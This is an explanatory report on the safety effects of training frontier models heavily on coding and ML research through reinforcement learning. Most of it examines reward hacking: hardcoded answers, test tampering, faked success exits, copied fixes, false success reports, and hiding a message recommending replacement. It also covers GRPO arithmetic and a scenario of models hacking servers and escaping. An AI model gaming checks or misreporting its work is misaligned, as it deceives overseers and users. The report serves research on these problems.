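# Safety consequences of specializing frontier AI models for coding and machine-learning research

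## How models are specialized for coding and machine-learning research

Specializing an AI model means devoting a large share of its training to one kind of work. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, devote much of their models' training to programming and the related work of research on building better AI models. A model trained this way may remain general, still able to translate a letter or explain a tax form, but much of its later training consists of attempts at programming tasks, which another program grades automatically.

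AI safety researchers ask whether this specialization creates risks beyond those of any very capable model. For instance, a model might learn to pass automated grading without doing the work, and then do the same in other tasks. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the training works.

### Two stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, including public code, and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The resulting model is good at continuing text, including half-written programs, but unreliable at completing tasks.

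The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task. A person, another model or a program scores each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Training for coding relies heavily on programs because they can score attempts continuously without anyone reading them.

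RL also shapes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI ability, and found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly the same time, models that reason at length arrived and the companies were focusing more on RL. The timing is weak evidence that these changes caused the faster rise, but it is consistent with the companies' decision to keep spending on RL.

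### What a coding agent is

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To fix a bug, it needs a way to open files and run commands. The harness provides this through ordinary code around the model that gives it instructions, tools and permissions. The model and harness together make a coding agent, which works on a software task over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing code.

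*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies, usually with some chain of thought and a request to use a tool, such as "search these files for this word". The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record of the session, and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the harness treats that reply as the final answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are well-known products of this kind. The permissions matter as much as the model. Some harnesses ask the user before running a command that is not on an approved list, and many have a planning mode in which the agent can read the code but not change it.

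### One training task from start to finish

Training a coding agent with reinforcement learning requires environments, each made up of a task, the computer it runs on, and a program that scores the result. Writing thousands of these by hand would be slow, so companies build them from the history of public software projects, which contains years of bug reports and the fixes that closed them. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the process Alibaba uses for its Qwen models.

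Suppose the bug is a memory leak in a Linux graphics driver. When setup fails midway, the driver doesn't release the memory it reserved. (Gui used a real repair of this kind among twenty tasks for testing models.) Someone reported the leak, a programmer submitted a change, and the maintainers accepted it. A change like this often includes both the repair and new tests that show it works. The Qwen pipeline separates the two, restores the project's files to their state just before the repair, and places them in a container, an isolated, disposable environment with everything needed to build and run the software.

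The next component is the scoring program, which runs a test suite, a set of automated checks that run the software and report pass or fail. Before anyone trains a model on the task, the pipeline runs the suite on both versions of the code. The suite must fail on the old version, which still has the leak, and pass on the repaired one. A suite that passes on both would reward an agent for doing nothing. If a scoring program fails this check, another AI agent reworks it.

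The model, acting as an agent, receives the bug report and the old driver code, but not the tests that will determine its score. It searches the code, guesses where the memory leak is, edits a file or two, perhaps compiles and tries the result, and stops. The scoring program then runs the hidden tests and gives a reward only if the code passes. The agent attempts the same fix many times, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the attempts that passed.

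A task is worth this effort only if the model passes some attempts and fails others, because otherwise there is no difference between good and bad attempts to learn from. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the model passes with probability *p*, the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. Gui runs a model repeatedly on each task and keeps the tasks where its score varies most. These tasks are at the edge of what the model can do, and that edge moves as the model improves, so builders need a steady supply of harder tasks.

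The two-version check shows that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one repaired version, but not that they match the bug report. The Qwen Team found reports only a few words long, reports that depended on a private Slack conversation, and tests that passed only if the output repeated a spelling mistake from the original code. In such cases the tests can fail a correct repair or pass a wrong one, and the model learns from the error either way. The team therefore built a separate agent to inspect each task. Its judgments agreed well with human labels on whether the instructions were clear, but noticeably less well on whether the tests matched the instructions, where its best score was about 81 out of 100 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Faulty tasks were far more common among those the model under training never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty comes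 from bad marking. Removing the faulty tasks improved the trained model on two of three public benchmarks and left it about level on the third.

The tests check only the final state of the code, not how the agent produced it. This leaves room for reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way the task's designer did not intend.

### What machine-learning research adds

A lot of machine-learning research is ordinary programming, which the environments above already train for. The rest is running experiments, which involves training a small model, changing something, reading the results, and deciding what to try next. The score for these tasks is usually a measured number rather than a pass or fail.

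Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes several tasks of this type. In one, Claude (Anthropic's family of models) gets code that trains a small AI model and is scored on how much faster it can make the code run while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-times figure alone.

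Other tasks require the model to reproduce finished research. CORE-Bench provides the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun the code and confirm the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Even an open research question can be scored automatically if someone defines a score. Anthropic had a group of agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method that reached performance *S* scored (*S* − *F*)/(*C* − *F*), where *F* was the weak supervisor's own performance and *C* was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was therefore the share of the gap between *F* and *C* that the method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.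 However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic presents all of these as tests of finished models. They have the same parts as a training environment, so a company could train a model on them by using the score as a reward. It is harder to establish how much companies do this. Much more public detail is available about training on bug repairs than about training on research tasks, and the evidence that today's models are specialized for research is largely the models' abilities and the companies' goals.

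### Why companies choose this emphasis

The first attraction of coding as a training target is that the results are easy to score at scale. The Qwen Team judges a scoring method by whether it is practical at the scale training needs, how much of the user's real intention it captures, and whether it holds up when a model tries to exploit it. Human expert review does well on the last two but is far too slow. Test suites are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of what the user wanted. Reinforcement learning needs vast numbers of scores, which favors tests, though they are no longer the only method even for code. Qwen scores web pages with an agent that clicks through the finished page in a browser, and long projects with an agent that checks the whole codebase against the specification.

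AI coding products also sell well. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026. The market barely existed two years earlier, and two companies share 70% of it. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool, according to Anthropic.

The companies also use these models themselves, because a model that is good at programming and running experiments speeds up work on the next one. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

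### How much of the companies' own work AI now does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only lines that went into production. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure is based on the number of lines, regardless of quality.

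Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports this alongside a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The two figures measure different things in different years, but the AI companies appear to be well ahead of the rest of the industry in using AI to write code.

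The share of research is smaller and harder to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies publish how much of their AI research and development AI performs. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its own, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure depends heavily on what "leads" means, and another company might define it differently.

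OpenAI's figures show that its agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the present system to "a parallel execution layer around human researchers", which seems about right.

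None of this measures whether better models arrive sooner as a result. The most direct attempt to measure that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

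### Three things people call specialization

Some models are trained only, or almost only, for code. The BigCode research project released one called StarCoder in 2023, and almost all of its training text was source code. Such a model can complete a function but is of little use for anything else.

A company can adapt a general model for programming and sell the coding version as a separate product with its own name. The Chinese company Moonshot appears to do this, since Gui's list of tested models includes kimi-k2.7-code alongside the general kimi-k3.

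People also call a general model "specialized" when most of its reinforcement learning (RL) is on code. Such a model has one name and one set of weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the same model that repairs a graphics driver also answers questions about a rash.

The leading models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are general models that have had heavy RL on code. There appears to be no public figure for the share of any leading model's RL that goes to code, so it is unknown whether code makes up most of it. Gui writes that training for the models behind coding agents relies mostly on automatically checked rewards, and the Qwen Team calls tasks built from real repositories a major source of coding data, but both describe only the coding part of training, not how large that part is. It is safe to say that code takes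 up a large share of these models' RL, but anything more exact is a guess. Results from experiments on a small code-only model, or on a coding version of a general model, may not apply to the general models that most people use.

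## What would make a risk specific to this kind of training

A coding agent can do harm for reasons unrelated to code. Any very capable model might mislead a user or carry out a bad instruction, and a company that trained its models mostly on law or chemistry would face that problem too. For specialization to add a risk of its own, three premises have to hold:

1. Training on coding and machine-learning research rewards certain habits and builds certain skills.
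2. Companies put the resulting models to work in places where those habits and skills can do unusual harm.
3. A model that was equally capable overall, but trained with another emphasis, would carry less of this risk.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. To support the first, researchers have to test the same model before and after coding RL, because a finished model that cheats may have learned to do so from its pretraining text. The second requires records of what agents can access and what they do in real work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a review of transcripts from real coding sessions, in which the research group Transluce found agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts showed severe cases. Neither kind of evidence settles the third premise, which is about a model with different training.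 Testing it requires building that model or finding a good stand-in.

### Training signal, skills and placement

Specialization could affect safety through the training signal, the skills a model gains, or the setting where people use it. These are worth separating because they have different remedies.

Training rewards a model according to the score each attempt receives, and in coding that score comes mostly from imperfect tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with math, where the scoring program usually compares the model's answer with a known correct one, so getting the reward is nearly the same as solving the problem. A coding agent often has access to the files its score depends on, which gives it more ways to get the reward without solving the problem. If training rewards this, the model may do the same in later work, and the remedy is better scoring.

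Better scoring does not reduce the risks that come from a model's skills. A model that can find a memory leak in an unfamiliar driver has much of the skill it needs to find a security hole there. Training with perfect tests would still build this ability, probably faster, because the model would learn from more accurate scores.

The risk from placement comes from access, because companies let coding agents run commands and change software that other people depend on. Inside an AI company, that software can include the code that trains the next model. The remedy is to restrict the agent's permissions and check its work.

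Placement fits the argument awkwardly because a model trained mainly on chemistry could do much the same damage if a company gave it the same permissions. Access alone therefore doesn't satisfy the third premise. Specialization still contributes, because a model's coding skill is the reason companies give it that access.

### The comparison that would test the third premise

Every leading model has had heavy RL on code, so none of them can serve as a control. Comparing different companies' models doesn't help much either, because they also differ in size, data and safety training. Older models had less coding RL, but they were also less capable at nearly everything.

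A proper test would train several copies of one model with the same amount of RL, each on a different kind of task, such as code, math or office work. Researchers would then give all the copies the same tests for cheating, hacking skill and sabotage, both in code and outside it. They would need several training runs of each kind, since runs on the same tasks can turn out differently.

Equal training doesn't produce equal ability. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) describes separate RL runs on math and code. Training on math improved the models' puzzle-solving but often made their coding worse, while training on code improved performance on most other kinds of task for a model that already followed instructions. The third premise concerns models that are equally capable overall, so researchers would have to match the copies on ability as well as training.

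Scoring also complicates the comparison. A coding run with tests the model can exploit and a math run with exact answers differ in both subject and scoring, so either could explain a gap between their results. To separate the two, the experiment would also need a coding run with tests the model can't exploit and a run on another subject with a scoring program it can exploit.

Researchers have already done parts of this experiment on small models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes RL runs that started from the same base model and trained on math, code, instruction-following, or a mix that also included general chat. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter versions a set of harmful requests and measured how often the answers were unsafe.

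| Tasks used in RL | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% |
| Instruction-following | 10.3% |
| Mix | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Math | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

On this measure, the coding run was safer than the base model and much safer than the general run. This is only weak evidence against the third premise, because a model could easily help with harmful requests without cheating on tests, or the reverse. Latif and colleagues also caution that the runs differed in their data and objectives.

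Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating directly, with a task they built from the Countdown number game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checked its answer. Only two of the eight models given the same RL learned to cheat. One was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding version of a general model, and the general model of the same size did not learn to cheat. But the other was a smaller general model from the same family.

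The gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models nearly closed when the researchers first trained them on worked examples, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and then gave them the same RL. On a separate set of short programming problems, the coding model cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and the general model in 38%. Khalifa and colleagues take the results as a sign that pretraining on code makes a model more susceptible to cheating. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered so few models and one of the two that cheated unprompted was a general model. It also concerns extra pretraining on code, whereas the specialization of the leading models comes largely from RL.

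There is better evidence that the quality of the scoring matters. Khalifa and colleagues also trained the general 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty that took away part of the reward whenever it cheated. As they raised the penalty, its cheating on the separate programming problems fell from 38% to 15%. The training task stayed the same, so the change in scoring made the difference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open OpenAI model on coding tasks that were deliberately easy to cheat, and its cheating on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%. Scoring may not be the only cause, though. When they ran RL on ordinary bug repairs, which nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat, one version of the model lied more often on a separate honesty test.

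No published study appears to have run the full comparison, even on small models. So far there is only indirect evidence about the third premise, and some of it suggests the premise is false.

### The case that narrow systems are safer

There is a reasonable argument that specialization should reduce risk. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could be Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job and together can do almost anything. Drexler was responding to a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has broad goals and can improve itself.

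Training a system for a limited task tends to remove abilities the task doesn't need, if the training penalizes the memory and computing time they use. Drexler compares such a system to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers. We could be confident that a translation system trained this way couldn't steer a car, even without understanding how it works inside. It also couldn't form a dangerous plan that depended on knowledge or skills it didn't have. People could have some systems propose work and others criticize it.

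Drexler applied this to AI research too. Research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing a training method or building a benchmark, none of which needs an agent that can do everything. A company could therefore automate its research with a set of specialized tools. Drexler also thought that skill in theorem proving or engineering design was less worrying than the ability to act flexibly among people, which could be used for political manipulation or simply to absorb people's attention. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. On this view, a company that moved its training from code to human relationships might make its model more dangerous, and the third premise would be backwards.

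I think Drexler's reasoning is sound for the narrow systems it describes, but the leading coding models are general models, and RL on code adds skills without removing the model's other skills. Their tasks are also less limited than translation, especially when an agent works for hours with command-line access.

A model trained only on code might be poor at manipulating people but still good at breaking into their computers. Drexler listed computer hacking and computer security among the services that companies could build as largely separate systems, but these two seem hard to separate because finding a fault is most of the work of both repairing and exploiting it.

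*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), by contrast, is a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models mainly to speed up AI research so that it can outpace its rivals. Its model Agent-1 is good at many things, especially helping with AI research. The environments that teach it to write code and browse the web also make it a good hacker. In a few staged demonstrations, it hides evidence that it failed a task in order to get better ratings. OpenBrain uses it for its own research anyway. By January 2027 in the story, the safety team finds that Agent-1's successor might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped, but the team has no evidence about whether it would try.

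The scenario therefore combines a flawed training signal, hacking skill and a sensitive placement, and shows how they could reinforce one another. It is a forecast, not evidence that its premises are true. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Much of the disagreement with Drexler is about which systems companies will build. So far they have mostly built general models with a heavy emphasis on code, which is closer to what *AI 2027* describes.

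### Gaming the score outside code

Another objection is that the alternatives to tests may be worse. Many tasks have no test, so companies train a separate model, called a reward model, to score the answers. Reward models have exploitable quirks too. Rogero describes one that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores began to mention such creatures, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train further models. As a result, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

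The problem doesn't require RL either. In another case Rogero cites, researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Tests look fairly good compared with reward models. The Qwen Team judged them fairly hard to exploit, and some of the cheating they allow is easy to catch. In the Countdown task, for example, cheating required changing a file, so comparing the files before and after would reveal it. A reward model's bias toward mentioning goblins is harder to notice until goblins appear in the trained model's output. A company that moved its training away from code might therefore be replacing a flawed scoring method with a worse one.

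The broadest evidence on gaming outside code comes from Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (May 2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They counted a model as gaming a task when it scored well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. They built eight settings, five without coding. In one, a customer-service agent was supposed to send every customer a link to rate its performance, but could withhold the link from angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. An email assistant could hide a message recommending that the user replace it. Two multiple-choice settings offered high scores for wrong or harmful answers. The coding settings included programming problems with one faulty test, which the model could pass only by writing incorrect code.

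All the leading models tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. To see where this came from, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after RL for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. The smallest rise was in an Olmo 3 pair, whose "before" model had already learned from reasoning written by RL-trained models. Averaged across the pairs, gaming rose in all but one of the settings.

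These results show that gaming also happens outside code, but they provide much less evidence about whether coding RL causes it. All four pairs had RL on both math and code, so a model that recorded an invalid sale could have learned the habit from programming tasks. The study has no pair whose RL excluded both, so it can't separate the effect of RL in general from the effect of RL on code.

The size of the increases suggests a link to coding. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the non-coding ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that many of the training environments were themselves coding tasks. But these are relative increases, which can be very large when the starting rate is low. For example, a rise from 2% to 8% is an increase of 300%. Before RL, some of the models were also too weak to get far enough to cheat in the more complicated settings,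 including a data-entry task that counted as coding. Part of the 301% may therefore reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that gaming of scores outside coding may increase further as companies extend RL to other agent tasks. If it does, the risk would seem to come from RL with exploitable scores, and coding would mainly be where companies first used it.

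## What counts as cheating on tests, and why training rewards it

Reward hacking, or cheating for short, depends on a gap between a task's score and its goal. An agent can pass the tests without fixing the bug, or pass them in a way the task's designer did not intend. Neither term implies that the model knows it is doing something wrong.

Khalifa and colleagues define cheating in their Countdown number game using two rewards. The proxy reward, the only one used in training, is 1 if an attempt passes the test file and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the attempt reaches the target under the game's rules and 0 otherwise. An attempt cheats when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

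*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a more general definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, which describes the scoring method instead of a single attempt. The definition compares the average score that a way of behaving earns, *J*, with how well it achieves the goal on average, *J\**. The scoring is hackable if some behaviors A and B exist for which *J*(A) < *J*(B) but *J\**(A) > *J\**(B). For example, A could be honest work that repairs 40% of bugs and passes the tests on those 40%, while B deletes the tests every time, which scores 100% and repairs nothing. The scoring is hackable even if no model has found B yet.

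### The forms it takes in code

Suppose the task is to write a function called `median`, which returns the middle value of a list of numbers, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The agent can see three tests:

- `median([3, 1, 2])` should return 2
- `median([5])` should return 5
- `median([9, 7, 8])` should return 8

A held-out test, which the agent can't see, checks that `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` returns 2.5.

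One way to cheat is to write down the answers for the known inputs:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if numbers == [5]: return 5
    if numbers == [9, 7, 8]: return 8
    return 0
```

This code passes all three visible tests and fails the held-out one. One of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained wrote a similarly crude function, which returned 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9], and 0 for everything else.

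The agent could instead tamper with the tests, deleting them or changing their expected values. This works only if the scoring program uses the agent's copy of the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found several models editing tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug repairs. The edits never helped, because the scoring program restores the original tests before running them.

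A third way is to make the program report success without doing the work. The agent's code could end the test run early with the exit code that means "all tests passed". In a milder case found by CAISI, a bug made a check inside a program fail, and OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug. In a hacking test, GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this as a success.

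Finally, the agent can copy an existing solution. Software projects usually keep their history in a system called git, which may include a later version with a working `median`. The copy passes all four tests, so held-out tests don't detect the cheating. Khalifa and colleagues' two numbers don't detect it either if the true reward depends only on whether the code works. Copying counts as cheating only if the goal includes how the agent gets the answer.

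In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's account of its own test records, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. This definition includes fetching answers, which they call "solution contamination". They call the other forms of cheating "grader gaming".

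### Telling cheating from other failures

An honest programmer who forgot about lists of even length might write this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

It passes the three visible tests and fails the held-out one, where it returns 3. On test results alone, it looks exactly like the version with the answers written in:

| Solution | Visible tests | Held-out test | Cheating? |
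|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | Pass | Pass | No |
| Method that ignores even-length lists | Pass | Fail | No |
| Answers written in for known inputs | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Finished function copied from a later version | Pass | Pass | Depends on the goal |

Telling a mistake from a cheat requires reading the code. Khalifa and colleagues used another model for this, and its labels matched those of human readers on 75% to 97% of the solutions, depending on the benchmark and on which model had written them. They didn't count a general method with a bug as cheating, even if it passed every visible test.

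Incomplete tests are a fault in the task, and they let through both mistakes and cheats. *The Verification Horizon* uses "false positive" for any wrong solution that passes the tests, and treats reward hacking as the special case in which the agent actively exploits a weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often false positives got into a set of passing attempts that a research group had used to train an open coding agent. Rajan ran 873 attempts whose code differed from the reference repair. In 19.4% of them, the code behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report. A model that reviewed the differences classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. Two other reviews by models put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the labels.

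One of the wrong fixes recognized the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prewritten table, which is plainly cheating. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, which might be a mistake. Training on this data rewards both equally, but a model could learn different things from them, since a habit of recognizing the test is useful on many more tasks than one particular bug.

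Ambiguous instructions cause a different problem. In one task in *The Verification Horizon*, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required an unrelated operator. An agent that reads the visible tests to find out what the user wants isn't cheating, because a programmer would do the same. An agent that follows the instruction exactly fails despite doing nothing wrong. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

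False reports of success also differ from reward hacking, which concerns how an attempt got its score. A false report is a false statement to a person, for example when an agent tells a user that all the tests pass but never ran them. The overstated success that Rogero describes in real coding sessions can happen without any score. The two overlap when a person or a model scores the agent's own account of its work, because the false account then earns the reward.

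### Three hard cases

While working on a SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI's o3 downloaded the newest version of the function it had to repair. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install software, but it counts the download as cheating because the benchmark simulates a situation in which nobody has fixed the bug yet. According to NIST's background page, whether something is cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

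In ordinary work, looking up an existing fix might be the best thing to do. If a company's program crashes because of a bug in a public library, its developers will be glad to learn that the library's maintainers fixed it last month. Looking up the fix is cheating only when it conflicts with the goal of the task. A high rate of lookups on a benchmark therefore means that the scores are unreliable, but it is weak evidence that a model would ignore a clear prohibition.

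Some tasks can't be solved as stated. Suppose one of the visible tests wrongly required `median([9, 7, 8])` to return 9. An agent could pass only by writing a special case for that input or tampering with the tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks in this way, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. An honest agent fails and explains why. An agent that corrects the faulty test and tells the user has also done something useful, since the user can reject the change. But a scoring program that only runs tests can't distinguish an open correction from a hidden one, because it doesn't process the agent's explanation.

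A model can also be wrong about what is impossible. In one Countdown puzzle, a trained model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It wrote that a search of simple combinations had found no solution, then rewrote the test file to accept anything. The puzzle does have a solution: 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57.

The last case is a thin wrapper around existing software. Python already includes a median function, so the agent could finish the `median` task with one line that imports it. That passes all four tests, and many programmers would call it the best answer. But if the task was to write the method from scratch, the agent has avoided the work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, treats delegating the work as a shortcut. For its tasks on speeding up code, it removes existing versions of that code from the computer, including versions for other kinds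 of processor. When an instruction doesn't say whether existing software is allowed, I don't think using it is clearly cheating.

### The arithmetic of reinforcement

Rogero calls it almost tautological that training strengthens cheating that succeeds. How much it does so depends on the other attempts at the same task. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

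push = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The technical name for this push is the advantage. A positive push makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely. With a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, groups of eight work out like this:

| Group of 8 attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Push on each pass | Push on each failure |
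|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest passes, 1 cheat, 5 failures | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 cheat, 7 honest failures | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 cheats | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by 8. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on this convention, and dividing by 7 gives about 1.21 and 2.47.

In the first group, the cheat gets the same push as each honest pass because the formula uses only the scores. The two honest passes together get twice as much push as the cheat. In the second group, no honest attempt passed, so the cheat gets all of the positive push, about twice what it got in the first group, and training makes the seven honest attempts less likely. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass.

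The lone cheat gets such a large push partly because the method divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the scores are the same. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives its exact size for very large groups: an improvement on a task that the model passes with probability *p* has a weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The weight is 2 when the model passes half the time and about 10 when it passes 1% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. With this variant, the pushes in the table would be 0.625 and 0.875, so a lone cheat would get 1.4 times as much as a pass in the first group. This weakens the effect, but the lone cheat still gets all of the positive push in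 its group.

The problem extends beyond deliberate shortcuts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same formula strongly reinforces an answer that a model guessed, which encourages more guessing.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence in GRPO's favor. It compared three training methods under an exploitable score, and GRPO was the most consistently resistant, although its hacking rate was still around 50%. The proposed explanation is that the division dilutes extreme scores. That may not help much with coding tests, where a cheat scores 1 like any other pass, so there is no extreme score to dilute.

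Training can only reinforce a cheat that the model tries, but the model doesn't have to try it often. If it cheats in 1% of attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one cheat is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Over 1,000 tasks, that is about 77 groups in which training could strengthen the habit. If the rate then rises to 5%, about a third of groups contain a cheat. Once every attempt at a task cheats successfully, all the scores are equal, so the training update from them is zero and can't move the model back towards honest work.

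Companies often drop tasks that a model never passes. But a filter based only on pass rates could keep dangerous tasks, because successful cheating makes an unsolved task look like a good task that is hard but solvable.

On easier tasks, doing the work honestly may be the simplest way to pass the tests. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. When the model couldn't see any of the real fix, 31% of its passing patches were the real fix. If a repair takes only a line or two, cheating may be no simpler.

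### Countdown-Code, where true success is known

In most real coding tasks, it takes a lot of work to check whether a solution that passes the tests is right. Khalifa and colleagues built a number game, Countdown-Code, in which they could check every attempt exactly. The original test is also exact, so an honest mistake can't pass it and be counted as cheating. They trained models with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts per problem.

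Most of the models didn't learn to cheat from RL alone, as expected, since RL has almost nothing to reinforce when a model practically never tries to cheat. Training on worked examples from o4-mini before RL changed this. The researchers had kept the examples that passed the tests, which is a common way to prepare training data but also keeps successful cheats. Models trained on these examples still almost never cheated at the start of RL, but several learned to exploit the tests within 100 training steps. The general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up cheating in 96% of attempts.

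The model's true success rate fell as its cheating rose. It had been able to solve some puzzles without cheating but largely stopped doing so, which suggests that cheating replaced the skill instead of adding to it.

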